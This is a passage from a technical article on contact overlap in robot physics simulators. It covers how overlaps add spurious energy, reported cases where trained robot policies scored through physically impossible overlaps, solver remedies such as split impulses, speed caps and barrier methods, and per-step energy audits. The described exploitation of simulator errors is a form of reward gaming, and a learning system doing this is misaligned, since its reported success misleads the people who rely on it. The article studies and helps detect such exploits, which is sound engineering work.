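Robotic assembly offers better measurements, because an overlap of a millimetre can decide whether a part fits. Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *IndustReal*, trained a simulated robot arm to insert pegs into holes with a clearance of 0.5 to 0.6 mm. They used Factory, a framework for simulating detailed contacts within NVIDIA's Isaac Gym. They argue that overlaps are unavoidable in such simulators, especially at real-time speed, and that an agent can exploit inaccurate collisions to increase its reward. Their remedy, the simulation-aware policy update, measures the overlap in each episode and uses it in training:

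1. Sample 1,000 points on the surface of the peg and inside it.
2. Convert the points to the socket's coordinates.
3. For each point inside the socket's material, calculate the distance to the nearest surface.
4. Take the largest of these distances as the overlap depth.

Because the program checks only a sample of points, it can underestimate the depth.

Tang and colleagues compared four ways of using this number. The baseline ignored it. A filter discarded every episode in which the depth exceeded 1 mm. A weight multiplied the return, the total reward of an episode, by

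1 − tanh(depth / ε)

where tanh is a function that rises smoothly from 0 towards 1, and ε sets how quickly the weight falls. The fourth variant used both the filter and the weight. The table shows how much of the return would count in two episodes, with ε set to 1 mm for illustration.

| Variant | Overlap of 0.5 mm | Overlap of 2 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% | 100% |
| Filter only | 100% | Episode discarded |
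| Weight only | 54% | 4% |
| Filter and weight | 54% | Episode discarded |

They then tested each variant in simulation with five random seeds and 1,000 trials per seed. They counted successes under several overlap limits, from less than 0.5 mm to no limit. The baseline, the filter alone and the weight alone had success rates of at most 40%, both with the 0.5 mm limit and with no limit. The filter and weight together had success rates between 84.9% and 87.6% across all the limits.

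Training with overlap information therefore worked much better, but only when it combined the filter and the weight. One possible reason, which the comparison does not test, is that the filter alone ignores overlaps under 1 mm, even though 1 mm is more than the clearance, while the weight alone keeps the worst episodes in the training data. The weight also makes bad episodes look better when returns are negative, because it shrinks the negative return.

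The three weaker variants scored badly both when every success counted and under the strict limit, so the results do not show that they had learned to force pegs through the socket wall. A policy that succeeded that way would have scored badly only under the strict limit. Overlap may have hindered their training less directly. The reward increased as the peg approached its final position, so a policy could have received part of it by pressing the peg into the rim of the hole without ever inserting it.

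Tang and colleagues did not measure energy, and limiting how deeply bodies overlap does not limit the energy they gain. The 10 kg robot in the earlier example climbed at 10 cm/s by pushing its feet 1 mm into the floor at every step, so a filter that removed only episodes with more than 1 mm of overlap would have kept all of its episodes.

In 600 later trials on a real robot, their complete system succeeded 83% to 99% of the time, depending on the task. The trials combined the overlap method with several others, so they do not show how much the overlap method contributed outside the simulator.

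### The same task with and without overlap

Another way to study the effect of overlap is to train the same policy in a simulator that doesn't allow it. In *Midas*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) built a robotics simulator whose contact method guarantees that bodies never intersect. They used it to train a gripper to lower a cylinder with a radius of 35 mm into a container with an inner radius of 40 mm. For comparison, they also trained the gripper on this task in PyBullet, the Python interface to the Bullet engine.

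The policy received the cylinder's position and set its velocity. It earned reward for moving the cylinder down inside the container, and a bonus of 100 to 200 points for reaching the target depth, with more points for reaching it sooner. No term in the reward penalized overlap.

Chen and colleagues trained one policy in Midas and another in Bullet, each for 30 rounds. After about 20 rounds, the Midas policy succeeded more than 90% of the time from random starting positions, and the Bullet policy about 75%. They then ran 200 tests and recorded where the cylinder ended up in the successful ones. An upright cylinder can be at most 5 mm off centre before it cuts into the wall. Every Midas success was within that limit, but 95% of the Bullet successes were outside it.

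So almost all of the successes in Bullet ended in positions that would be impossible with real objects. This is stronger evidence that a trained policy can score through overlap than the hide-and-seek anecdotes are. But the policy also learned more slowly in Bullet, so overlap did not make the task easier overall. The final positions also don't show any energy gain, because the gripper was still holding the cylinder and the gripper's motors could have kept the cylinder pressed into the wall.

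Differences in how simulators represent shapes may explain part of the result. Bullet surrounds objects with a collision margin, which Chen and colleagues report is fixed at 1 mm. In another of their tests, neither a 9 mm nor a 9.9 mm beam would fit into a 10 mm notch in Bullet, although both should. If Bullet also represented the container inaccurately, the policy may have had to solve a slightly different task.

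Overlap can also hold objects together. When Chen and colleagues had the simulated gripper pick up a cup with a 2 mm wall in Bullet, one jaw passed through the wall, and the cup stayed stuck to the gripper after the jaws opened.

### Recent reports from robot benchmarks

There appears to be no published case from 2025 or 2026 in which a policy in Isaac Lab, MuJoCo, Newton, Brax or Genesis learned to launch itself, hover or accelerate using energy from overlaps and that energy was measured, and no report that traces a real robot's failure to such energy. General warnings are easier to find. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists overlaps, spurious impulses and contacts that stick when they should slide among the errors that a policy can learn to exploit. It adds that the time step, collision shapes, solver tolerance and contact softness determine which of these errors an optimizer can find.

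The most detailed recent measurements come from simulator errors that policies ran into by accident. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined robot policies on five simulated benchmarks. In one episode, the policy LingBot-VA placed a can in a basket and let go. Within one 4 ms step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 m/s, although the robot was not touching it. The 10 g can gained 2.4 J, enough to lift it almost 25 m without air resistance.

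In the episodes that Zhou and colleagues traced, the PhysX engine reported overlaps between parts of the can and the basket that were typically 15 mm apart. The cause was a shortcut in the engine's distance calculation, which treats triangles below a threshold size as if they had no area. The threshold in that version works out at about 1.7 cm², large enough to include pieces of a thin basket wall. The false contacts they tested disappeared with the much smaller threshold of a later version.

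PhysX then removed the imaginary overlap in one step, as plain position-based dynamics does with a real one. The median reported depth across 99 such errors was 21.5 mm. Dividing this by the 4 ms time step gives a pop-out speed of 5.4 m/s, close to the typical measured change of 4.4 m/s. With a 2 ms time step, the same depth would give 10.8 m/s.

Whether the can is thrown out of the basket depends heavily on the physics engine. When Zhou and colleagues placed the can in the basket at 300 resting poses, with no robot present, PhysX threw it out in 91% of them. MuJoCo, which removes an overlap over several steps, threw it out in 5%.

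These errors usually harmed the policy's score. In five tasks with thin-walled containers, LingBot-VA failed 44 times, and 40 of those failures included a contact error. The benchmark's scripted demonstrations failed in the same way, although no search process had selected them for their score. After the researchers fixed the distance calculation, the policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, compared with 89 before.

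Errors sometimes helped LingBot-VA succeed. On the same five tasks, 19 of its successes contained an error, and occasionally a thrown can landed back in the basket. Zhou and colleagues replayed the recorded actions with a limit on how fast PhysX could push the affected object out of an overlap. The limit turned 21 of the 40 failures into successes and 10 of the 19 successes into failures.

A policy trained on these scores could occasionally earn a reward for a lucky throw and, much more often, lose a reward for placing the object correctly. It might then learn to avoid a placement that works in reality. These results don't show that a policy had learned to use the error.

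Bad starting poses also occur in practice. Zhou and colleagues found that 650 of the 2,000 stored starting states in LIBERO, a benchmark that runs on MuJoCo, had objects inside the floor or table, up to 37.7 mm deep. MuJoCo pushed these objects out at up to 1.83 m/s before the robot had touched them. The objects came to rest before the policy began to act, so it could not use the energy. One policy succeeded in 96.2% of the episodes with these starts and 94.8% of the others.

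On RoboLab, a benchmark that uses PhysX, a simple rule flagged 179 of 4,800 episodes because an object kept moving with the gripper after the gripper had opened. The researchers checked 20 of these, and in 10 the object had stuck to the gripper or passed through it, much like the cup in Bullet. Leaving out all the flagged episodes raised one policy's success rate from 28.1% to 29.2%, so there is no sign that sticking objects had inflated its score.

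### Penalties and early endings

A penalty can discourage overlap without preventing it. Kim, Saito and colleagues (2026) used such a penalty in *ConCent* when training a robot to put a 40 mm block into a 42 mm square hole, which leaves 1 mm on each side. They represented the objects as groups of small spheres and adjusted the spheres to bring the simulation closer to a recorded demonstration on a real robot. They then rewarded the policy for making the same contacts in the same order as the demonstration.

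Only 78 of the 512 spheres had touched anything in the demonstration, so the simulator applied contact forces only to those. Overlap involving the other 434 could not create energy, because the solver never pushed them out. Instead, the policy lost some reward when one of them overlapped another object, and the episode ended with a fixed penalty if any overlap exceeded a set threshold.

Ending an episode early when bodies overlap discourages overlap only if it lowers the policy's total score. Suppose a policy loses 1 point per step and has 100 steps left. Ending the episode saves it 100 points, so if the penalty for overlap is below 100, the policy scores higher by overlapping on purpose. If the policy gains points at each step instead, it loses those future points when the episode ends, so a smaller penalty is enough.

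On a real robot, the full method inserted the block in 16 of 20 attempts, while three reduced versions succeeded in 4, 6 and 10. The reduced versions changed the shape of the contact surfaces, the reward for making contacts, or both, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of the overlap penalty. With 20 attempts each, the difference between 16 and 10 could also be due to chance.

Kim and colleagues also had trouble training on graphics processors, where hundreds of simulations run at once. With physical collisions enabled for all 512 spheres, training was stable in 256 parallel simulations. With 512 or more simulations, the contacts exceeded the memory allocated for them, the simulator dropped some, and training broke down in all three runs. A dropped contact lets bodies sink into each other, so running more simulations in parallel can itself cause overlap.

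Policies can also transfer well without any explicit penalty for overlap. In *InsertAnything*, Ma, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained insertion policies in Isaac Lab, the successor to Isaac Gym, using Factory for the contacts. Their reward combines alignment, insertion depth, bonuses for progress and penalties for large or abrupt actions, but has no term for overlap. One policy, trained on a single hexagonal peg, succeeded in 95.0% of attempts across eight real insertion tasks it had never encountered. It had advantages unrelated to overlap, such as force readings from the fingertips and training with randomly varied friction.

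The reward may still have discouraged overlap indirectly. The policy earned little for moving the peg down unless it was first lined up with the hole, so pressing it into the rim brought little benefit. On a hexagonal peg with a clearance of 0.1 mm, the new reward reached a success rate of 98.2%. A more conventional reward left the rate near zero when training aimed directly for the bottom of the hole. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the conventional reward encouraging downward motion before the peg is aligned. They did not measure overlap, so it is unclear whether the successful policy also produced less of it.

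Research on robot hands has a similar gap. Many policies for these hands learn to imitate recorded human movements, which researchers first adapt to the shape of the robot's hand. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* found that if researchers address overlap at all, they do so in the adapted recording and never in the policy's behaviour. Of the methods it reviewed, only TopoRetarget has reported overlap measurements, which give the maximum depth and the share of frames with more than 2 mm. The method is designed to keep overlap within 1 mm while adapting a recording, and it never allows more than 30 mm. But its developers did not measure overlap once a policy was imitating the movement, and a policy that imitates a recording without overlap can still press the fingers into the object.

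## Contact solvers that limit the energy they add

A penalty in the reward discourages some overlaps but leaves the contact error in the simulator. Engine developers have also changed the solver, mostly by discarding or limiting the speed that objects gain when it corrects an overlap.

### Split impulses

Split impulses apply the idea of pure projection in a velocity-based solver. Besides its real velocity, each body gets a temporary one that includes the speed needed to reduce the overlap. The solver moves the body using the temporary velocity, then discards it.

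In the test case, with a correction fraction of 0.2, the temporary velocity is 1 m/s in the first step and 0.8 m/s in the second. After 20 steps, the overlap is 0.6 mm. The body never has any kinetic energy, but it overlaps the floor for longer than under Baumgarte stabilization, where it clears the floor in five steps.

As with any projection, the lift still adds m · g · d of potential energy. The robot that climbed by pushing its feet 1 mm into the floor could therefore still climb, but each correction would lift it 0.2 mm instead of 1 mm.

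PhysX, the NVIDIA engine behind Isaac Lab, works this way. According to NVIDIA's *Rigid Body Dynamics*, the position iterations include the overlap correction and determine how far bodies move. The velocity iterations then leave out the correction and determine the velocity that bodies keep, so the velocity PhysX reports for a body in contact may not match the distance it just moved. By default, PhysX runs four position iterations and one velocity iteration.

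The protection depends on the velocity iterations. NVIDIA recommends one by default, but says PhysX's newer solver often works without any unless the scene starts with large geometric errors. With such an error, such as a body that starts 5 cm inside the floor, the body could keep its correction speed if there is no velocity iteration. In the PhysX tests by Zhou and colleagues, the can that flew out of a basket moved at close to the full correction speed. A missing or ineffective velocity iteration could explain this, but so could other settings.

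### Relaxation passes

Box2D's current solver gets a similar result by solving the contacts twice. Catto describes the method in Box2D's *Solver2D* (2024), a comparison of eight solvers that he programmed in one small test engine:

1. Solve the contacts and joints with the overlap correction included.
2. Move the bodies at the resulting velocities.
3. Solve the contacts and joints again without the correction, and leave the bodies where they are.

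Catto calls the last step relaxation. It can slow a body that is moving out of the floor, even though a contact cannot pull, because the solver only requires the total impulse over the whole time step to be a push. If the correction has just applied 1 kg·m/s, relaxation can remove any part of it. In the test case it removes all of it, so the body ends the time step at rest after moving 1 cm.

Relaxation also prevents warm starting from repeating the push that removed the overlap. Warm starting, which many engines use to help stacks settle, begins each step with the impulses from the previous step. Without relaxation, those impulses would include that push.

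A single relaxation pass may not remove all the added energy when contacts affect each other, as in the following example, which has no published source. A uniform 1 kg plank lies flat with both ends 5 cm inside the floor, and the correction sends it up at 1 m/s, giving it 0.5 J of kinetic energy. The relaxation pass first stops the left end, which speeds up the right end to 1.5 m/s. It then stops the right end, which sets the left end moving again at 0.75 m/s. The plank keeps 0.094 J, or 19% of the energy. A second pass reduces this to about 1% of the original. PhysX's single velocity iteration could leave a similar remainder if it handles the contacts one after another.

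Box2D's measure of a solver's computation is the number of passes it makes through all the contacts and joints in one time step. With four main iterations and two secondary ones, plain Baumgarte stabilization needs 6 passes. Soft contacts with relaxation need 8, as does correcting positions separately with pseudo-velocities, which Box2D did from 2007. The solver Catto chose for Box2D 3.0 needs 10. To compare solvers using roughly the same amount of computation, he suggests giving the Baumgarte solver eight main iterations and the new solver four. Catto reports that relaxation improves the simulation dramatically, but he compares the solvers on video and publishes no energy measurements.

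The new solver divides each time step into substeps, which would make Baumgarte stabilization push bodies apart faster. The solver avoids this by using soft contacts, which behave like damped springs with a set frequency. Catto's sample code uses 5 Hz and critical damping. With those values and h = 0.01 s, the body in the test case moves out at 0.29 m/s in the first step instead of 1 m/s, and relaxation then stops it. But the overlap shrinks by only about 6% per step, so it takes about 75 steps to fall below 0.6 mm.

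A higher frequency removes overlap faster, but Catto recommends keeping it below half the number of steps per second, or 30 Hz for a 60 Hz simulation. Substeps raise that limit.

Augmented Vertex Block Descent, the 2025 method of Giles and colleagues, corrects overlap at almost the same rate, but the body keeps the speed it gains from the correction, which a complete relaxation pass would remove.

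When the solver shipped under the name Soft Step, Box2D (2024) described it as more stable than version 2.4 in almost every way, and better at handling large mass ratios, long chains and tall stacks. It is slightly worse at vertical stacks of boxes, the task Catto had designed the old solver for. Box2D still lists Soft Step as its solver.

### Speed caps

Another remedy keeps the correction speed but caps it at a value c. A body that the correction pushes straight up then rises by at most c² / (2g). A cap of 5 m/s allows a rise of 1.3 m, or 12.5 J per kilogram, and a cap of 1 m/s allows 5 cm, or 0.5 J per kilogram.

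A cap takes effect only when the overlap is deep enough that the correction speed would otherwise exceed c. Under Baumgarte stabilization, this threshold depth is c · h / β. With β = 0.2 and a cap of 1 m/s, it is 5 cm at h = 0.01 s but only 5 mm at h = 0.001 s. A cap is therefore most useful with short time steps, where Baumgarte stabilization pushes objects apart fastest. At h = 0.001 s, a cap of 1 m/s reduces the energy in the test case from 50 J to 0.5 J.

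The cap also limits how much energy a body can gain by striking the floor with a light limb and then locking the joint. With a cap of 1 m/s, the 2 kg body in the earlier example leaves the floor with 1 J instead of 6.25 J, and 1 J is less than its motor supplied. A heavier body could still gain energy, because the cap limits only speed and kinetic energy also depends on mass.

The speed cap limits the energy from repeated ejections less effectively than the energy from a single one. Suppose a controller recreates a deep overlap at every landing, and the body loses all its energy before the next ejection. Each ejection then adds ½ · c² per kilogram, and the body is in the air for 2c / g seconds, so the average power is c · g / 4 per kilogram. A 10 kg robot with a cap of 1 m/s could receive about 25 W. Halving the cap cuts the height of each hop to a quarter but only halves the power.

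The usual name for this setting is maximum depenetration velocity. NVIDIA's 2021 source code for PhysX allows any value above zero, up to the largest number the program can store, and states no default. Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.sim.schemas.schemas_cfg* sets the default to "None", which leaves the robot's or object's existing value unchanged. Researchers who don't set a value themselves therefore can't assume that their training runs use a low limit.

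According to Unity's documentation, very large values of *Physics.defaultMaxDepenetrationVelocity* can make the simulation unstable, while with very small values the bodies may not separate. The sample code uses 5 m/s.

PhysX has two related limits, but both are poor substitutes for limiting the energy that contacts add. One limits a body's total speed, but NVIDIA notes that the engine applies it before solving the contacts, so a contact correction can briefly push the body's speed above it. The other limits the impulse at a contact and is effectively unlimited by default. Lowering it would weaken ejections, but it would also weaken the impulses that stop bodies in ordinary landings. Throwing a resting 2 kg body upward at 2.5 m/s takes an impulse of 5 kg·m/s, and so does stopping the same body when it lands at that speed.

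### Scaling the impulse to conserve energy

*Energy Stability and Fracture for Frame Rate Rigid Body Simulations* (Su, Schroeder and Fedkiw, 2009) describes a way to simulate breaking objects with only one time step per video frame, or 30 steps a second. In one scene, a pillar shattered on the ground and small shards bounced unrealistically high. The paper's remedy is an energy clamp, which calculates how much each contact impulse would change the kinetic energy and shrinks any impulse that would increase it.

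For a point mass m with upward velocity v, an upward impulse j multiplied by a factor ε changes the kinetic energy by

ε · j · v + ε² · j² / (2m)

This is zero when ε = 0, which means no impulse at all, and also when

ε = −2 · m · v / j

If ε is greater than 1, the full impulse removes energy, so the solver applies it unchanged. If ε is between 0 and 1, the full impulse would add energy, so the solver multiplies it by ε. If ε is negative, even a small impulse would add energy, so the solver discards the impulse.

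In the first penalty-spring example, a 1 kg body moving down at 1 m/s received an impulse of 3 N·s and left with 2 J instead of 0.5 J. The clamp gives

ε = −2 · 1 · (−1) / 3 = 2/3

so the impulse shrinks to 2 N·s, and the body leaves at 1 m/s with the same 0.5 J. For a point mass on a fixed floor, the clamp simply prevents the body from leaving faster than it arrived. It does not prevent spurious bounce. A ball that should stop dead can still bounce back at full speed, because that conserves energy.

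The clamp also prevents the energy gain in the example of the heavy body with the light limb. After the joint locks, the 2 kg body moves down at 0.25 m/s. Without the clamp, the correction would apply an impulse of 5.5 N·s and throw the body up at 2.5 m/s, with 6.25 J of kinetic energy. The clamp multiplies the impulse by 0.18, so the body moves up at 0.25 m/s with 0.06 J.

But the clamp cannot separate overlapping bodies that are at rest. In the test case v is zero, so ε is zero and the solver discards the whole impulse. The body stays 5 cm inside the floor. A simulator that uses the clamp therefore needs a separate position correction.

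Su and colleagues extend the formula to two rotating bodies by including the angular momentum of each. If one body is an elevator or another platform with a prescribed motion, they measure velocities relative to the platform. Otherwise the clamp would stop the platform from lifting anything.

Su and colleagues trace the energy gains that prompted this work to friction and to solvers that combine a body's position at one moment with its velocity at another, rather than to overlap correction. Friction can add energy even when a cube falls on the ground with a fairly small time step. The researchers also found that fast rotation could increase the energy of poorly conditioned bodies, such as thin shards, more than tenfold in a single step. They handle this with another correction, which turns the body to a nearby orientation with the right kinetic energy and leaves its angular momentum unchanged.

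The clamp can also fail if it uses a position and a velocity from different moments. Suppose a 1 kg ball falls at 5 m/s and the program updates its velocity before its position. At 30 steps a second, the ball speeds up to 5.33 m/s and seems to gain 1.7 J, because its potential energy doesn't drop until the program moves it. A clamp that checked total energy between the two updates would stop the ball from accelerating. Su and colleagues therefore compare energies only when position and velocity belong to the same moment.

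Su and colleagues had to leave one contact calculation unclamped because clamping it made bodies jitter when they rested on each other. Every supporting impulse counted as an energy gain compared with the state at rest, so the clamp removed the support. The unclamped calculation only updates positions, and the solver later removes its effect on velocity. Su and colleagues saw no harm from leaving it unclamped but acknowledge that it might still let energy grow. Shrinking or discarding an impulse also weakens friction, although they report that their solver rarely has to discard one.

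### Implicit springs

An explicit penalty spring applies the force from the start of the step. An implicit spring, which ODE's softness settings can imitate, uses the force from the end of the step instead. As the body moves in, this is the strongest force during the step, so the contact removes more energy from the body than the spring stores. As the body moves out, it is the weakest, so the spring returns less energy than it stored. The error therefore always reduces the energy, provided that the force grows steadily with depth and the program includes the contact in the step when the body crosses the surface.

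The solver has to find the final position and the force together. For one body on one spring, with depth x and velocity v measured inwards, the solution is

v_new = (v − h · (k/m) · x) / (1 + r)

This formula differs from the explicit one only in the division by 1 + r. With r = 3, a 1 kg body that arrives at 1 m/s and is 1 cm deep at first detection leaves at 0.5 m/s with 0.125 J of kinetic energy, compared with 2 J for the explicit spring.

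Late detection could still be a problem, because the spring is already compressed when the contact begins. For a single undamped spring it turns out to be harmless. After the first contact step, the body's kinetic energy plus the spring's energy is

(1 + r · s²) / (1 + r)

times the kinetic energy on arrival. Since the entry fraction s is at most 1, the ratio never exceeds 1. Each further step can only reduce the total, so the body cannot leave with more than it brought.

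A body that starts inside the floor can still gain energy with an implicit spring. In the test case with k = 30,000 N/m, it leaves at 3.75 m/s with 7.0 J, compared with 112.5 J for the explicit spring. A smaller time step increases the gain because the implicit spring dissipates less of its stored energy. At h = 0.001 s, the body leaves with 28.7 J.

Implicit springs also remove energy that should remain. The body with r = 3 should have bounced back with its full 0.5 J but kept only a quarter of it. A running robot whose feet rely on springy contact would have to do more work than it should. Having many contacts also turns the single division into a system of equations that links all the bodies touching each other.

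PhysX has offered implicit springs, called compliant contacts, since version 5.1. NVIDIA recommends them for unstable contact arrangements and notes that they work best when the number and positions of contact points change little from step to step. They are an exception to the split-impulse rule, because the velocity iterations keep the spring's push. Switching to compliant contacts to stabilize a scene can therefore make bodies that start out overlapping pop apart at speed again. An optional setting makes the response independent of mass, with the same advantages and risks as in Rapier.

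### Springs that return exactly what they store

A simulator can also aim to neither add nor remove energy. Engineers in computational mechanics have developed schemes that do this for collisions between deformable bodies. Su and colleagues cite Armero and Petocz's 1998 work on frictionless contact as an example.

One way to conserve energy is to choose the force so that its work over the step exactly equals the energy that the spring gives up:

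force · distance moved = energy stored before − energy stored after

If the program also moves the body at the average of its old and new velocities, the change in kinetic energy equals the work done on the body. The total energy then stays constant for a time step of any size.

If the body reaches a spring of 30,000 N/m at 1 m/s, with h = 0.01 s and a step starting exactly at the surface, it ends that step 5.7 mm deep and almost at rest, with 0.01 J of kinetic energy and 0.49 J in the spring. Two steps later it is outside the floor, moving at 1 m/s with 0.5 J of kinetic energy. The method also handles entry and exit correctly, because it compares stored energies and the stored energy outside the floor is zero.

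The body may enter or leave the floor during the step, so the force depends on the final position in a more complicated way than in an implicit spring. The solver usually has to find the force by repeated approximation. Su and colleagues wanted fast simulation, so they rejected a comparable energy-conserving method for rotating bodies that required solving a nonlinear equation iteratively.

In the test case, this accuracy is a disadvantage because the scheme gives the body all 37.5 J initially stored in the spring, which no motor supplied. The table compares the remedies with gravity off and a spring stiffness of k = 30,000 N/m.

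| Test case, kinetic energy on leaving | h = 0.01 s | h = 0.001 s |
|---|---|---|
| Baumgarte, β = 0.2 | 0.5 J | 50 J |
| Same, with a cap of 1 m/s | 0.5 J | 0.5 J |
| Split impulse or complete relaxation | 0 J | 0 J |
| Energy clamp | Body stays in the floor | Body stays in the floor |
| Explicit spring | 112.5 J | 37.5–37.8 J |
| Implicit spring | 7.0 J | 28.7 J |
| Energy-conserving spring | 37.5 J | 37.5 J |

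When a body arrives from outside, however, the energy-conserving spring returns the correct energy, while the implicit spring returns too little.

### Preventing overlap

Smaller time steps reduce only the overlaps that come from motion. Continuous collision detection finds the moment of impact within a step, which prevents many deep overlaps, but NVIDIA warns that in PhysX it can skip simulated time and make touching objects jam.

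Barrier methods go further and prevent bodies from overlapping. Midas, the simulator Chen and colleagues used for their insertion task, uses a barrier method called Incremental Potential Contact. The method's contact force begins when two surfaces come within a small set distance of each other and grows without limit as the gap closes, so no finite speed or motor force can push one body into another.

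The program finds the next positions by minimizing a quantity that combines the inertia of the bodies with h² times the energy in deformation, contact and joints. Each time it improves its guess, it uses continuous collision detection to make sure that no body passes through another on the way to its new position. Without this check, a fast body could jump over the thin region where the barrier acts.

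A barrier is a very stiff implicit spring outside the surface, so the same energy argument applies. For a body that moves straight towards a fixed floor, the barrier can remove energy but not add any. The argument does not cover rotating bodies with complicated shapes, or a solver that stops before reaching the minimum, so tracking the energy would still be worthwhile.

A barrier would also prevent the climbing robot's exploit. The robot gained height because the floor did not resist its feet until the time step after the motors extended them. With a barrier, the floor resists the feet in the same time step, so the motors have to do the work of lifting the robot.

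The method cannot start with overlapping bodies, because the barrier energy is defined only for bodies with a gap between them. Chen and colleagues began each attempt from a position without overlap. The 650 starting states in LIBERO with objects inside the floor or table would have to be repaired before such a simulator could use them, and the repair would move bodies without any motor doing work.

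Each step also takes more computation than in a conventional engine, because the program has to solve a nonlinear problem and repeat the collision check in every round. To speed up the check, Midas lets each rigid body stretch very slightly and describes it with 12 numbers instead of the usual 6. Every point then moves in a straight line during the search for the next positions, so the program doesn't have to test curved paths.

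Bodies in Midas never touch, but Chen and colleagues report that users can reduce the gap between them to a ten-millionth of a metre. In Midas, the gripper inserted the 9.9 mm beam that would not fit in Bullet. It also held the thin-walled cup without passing through it, even at ten times the normal gripping force.

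## Energy accounts and overlap checks for trained controllers

Researchers often work with an engine whose contact solver they can't change, or have to judge a controller that someone else has trained. They can still find out whether it gained spurious energy by applying the energy account at every time step, with a tolerance for integration errors:

E_new − E_old ≤ W_motors + W_other + tolerance

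E is the mechanical energy, and W is the work done during the step by the motors and other modelled sources. If the account leaves out negative work, and a robot's motors absorb 10 J by braking in every stride, up to 10 J of spurious energy per stride can go undetected.

For each step, the log needs:

- the position and velocity of every body, along with its mass and inertia
- the force or torque that each motor really applied, after any limits, and the speed of its joint before and after the step
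- the energy in any springs that belong to the model
- the impulse at each contact, the relative velocity of the two surfaces before and after it, and the overlap depth
- any change that the program makes to the bodies outside the physics

An energy account needs a separate entry for position resets, which are easy to forget and can add or remove energy without any force. *Energy-Efficient Arm Reaching for a Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test of one robot arm in MuJoCo in which the program returned the robot's base and its 36 other joints to their default positions after every 2 ms substep.

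Some software calculates part of the energy account. The robotics library Pinocchio has functions for kinetic and potential energy, but its potential energy covers only gravity, so users have to add the energy of any springs themselves. Algoryx's *Energy calculations* describes a physics engine that reports each body's energy changes after every step. The engine counts all external forces as dissipative, so a user who applies one to a body has to check where its work appears.

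### A jump with too much energy

Suppose a 10 kg robot jumps from a crouch and its centre of mass rises 50 cm. This takes 10 · 9.81 · 0.5 = 49 J, but the motors did only 30 J of work, enough for 31 cm. At least 19 J came from somewhere else. With h = 0.001 s, the log might look like this:

| Part of the jump | Rise in energy | Motor work | Unexplained energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-off, 200 steps | 28 J | 30 J | None |
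| Next step | 21 J | 0 J | 21 J |
| Flight to the highest point | 0 J | 0 J | None |
| Whole jump | 49 J | 30 J | 19 J |

The robot gained 21 J in a single time step, which raised its speed from 1.6 to 2.6 m/s. Under plain position-based dynamics, this could happen if its legs were locked and its feet started the step 2.6 mm inside the floor. The total for the whole jump is only 19 J because joint friction removed 2 J during push-off.

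### Timing errors in the log

As with the energy clamp, the position and velocity in each energy calculation must belong to the same moment. The force and velocity in each power calculation must also match. According to MuJoCo's documentation, its main step function first computes the accelerations for the current time and then advances the state by one time step. A program that reads force and velocity after the call and multiplies them therefore combines the force from the start of the step with the velocity from the end.

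The error can be as large as the energy change itself. When a floor stops a 1 kg ball that arrives at 5 m/s, the impulse is 5 kg·m/s and the ball loses 12.5 J. Multiplying the impulse by the velocity before impact gives a loss of 25 J, and multiplying it by the velocity after impact gives no loss. Only the average of the two velocities gives the correct loss.

Motor work should also be calculated from the average of the velocities before and after each step. Under semi-implicit Euler, the distance moved in a step depends on the new velocity, so multiplying force by that distance overstates the work while a body speeds up. For a motor that accelerates a 10 kg mass with 300 N, the excess is 0.45 J per step at h = 0.01 s, which would hide a spurious energy gain of the same size.

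Even a correct log doesn't balance exactly. For a body moving vertically, semi-implicit Euler adds an error of

m · g · h · (v_new − v_old) / 2

in each step. This comes to 1 J for a 10 kg robot that reaches 2 m/s during push-off at h = 0.01 s. Researchers can calculate this error and subtract it instead of setting a generous tolerance. Turning limbs add errors that are harder to calculate, but running the same motor commands with the robot suspended in the air gives an estimate of their size.

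Treating gravity as a source of work and leaving out potential energy would remove the error in the formula. But the account would then omit the energy added when the program lifts a body by changing its position directly, as happens with the robot that climbs by pushing its feet 1 mm into the floor. To catch these lifts, the log can include each body's displacement minus h · v_new. Any difference is a direct correction to position, and its upward component times the body's weight is the energy added.

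### Why each contact needs its own account

An energy total over a whole episode can miss a large gain. If a robot starts and ends at rest in the same place, its mechanical energy hasn't changed, so the total shows no gain even if one contact threw the robot into the air.

Checking each step separately can miss small gains that add up. The climbing robot gains 0.098 J in each 0.01 s step, which is within a tolerance of 0.1 J per step but amounts to 9.8 W. An additional limit on the energy gained over a full second would catch this, unless joint friction removes energy at the same rate.

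Losses elsewhere in the body can also hide a gain. Suppose a walking robot loses 5 J at its front foot in the same step as its back foot gains 3 J from an overlap. The robot's total energy falls by 2 J, so nothing looks wrong. A separate account for each contact shows the 3 J. It adds up

impulse · (u_old + u_new) / 2

where u is the speed at which the two surfaces separate, negative while they approach. The sum falls as the contact absorbs energy and rises as it returns energy. If it ever rises above zero, the contact has given out more than it took in.

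The energy sum should run from first touch to separation, so that it includes the energy a springy contact stores and then returns. Engines may create and delete contact points as a foot rolls, so it is safer to keep one account per pair of bodies than one per point. Friction needs a separate sum, because a sliding foot can lose more energy to friction than it gains from the normal force, and a combined sum would hide that gain.

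Using relative speed also handles moving platforms. A lift that carries a 10 kg robot upwards at 1 m/s does real work on it at a rate of 98 W. The account for the whole robot must include this work under W_other, or it will show a false breach. The work doesn't appear in the contact's own account, because the robot's feet and the lift floor move together.

Engineering software already separates these terms. *Statement of energy balance*, a page of software documentation, lists the work done by contact penalties alongside kinetic energy, friction losses and the work of external loads. The total should stay constant, generally to within 1%. But because the total subtracts the contact penalties' work, it can stay constant even while the contacts add energy, so a user looking for spurious energy has to examine the contact term itself.

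### The passivity observer and controller

Researchers in haptics built a running energy account for virtual objects more than twenty years ago. Hannaford and Ryu (2002), in *Time-domain passivity control of haptic interfaces*, called it a passivity observer. At every sample it adds the force times the velocity times the sampling period:

E_obs = h · (f₁ · v₁ + f₂ · v₂ + … + fₙ · vₙ)

The sign convention makes the product positive when energy flows into the virtual object. A negative sum means that the object has given out more energy than it received. A passivity controller then adds a damping force α · v, with

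α = −E_obs / (h · v²)

which is just enough to absorb the deficit within one sample. For a deficit of 0.002 J, a sampling period of 0.001 s and a handle moving at 0.1 m/s, α is 200 N·s/m and the damping force is 20 N. If the handle moves at only 0.01 m/s, the force has to be 200 N. A patent on the method, *Time domain passivity control of haptic interfaces*, notes that the force may exceed what the motors can produce, especially at low speed. The rest of the deficit then carries over to the next sample.

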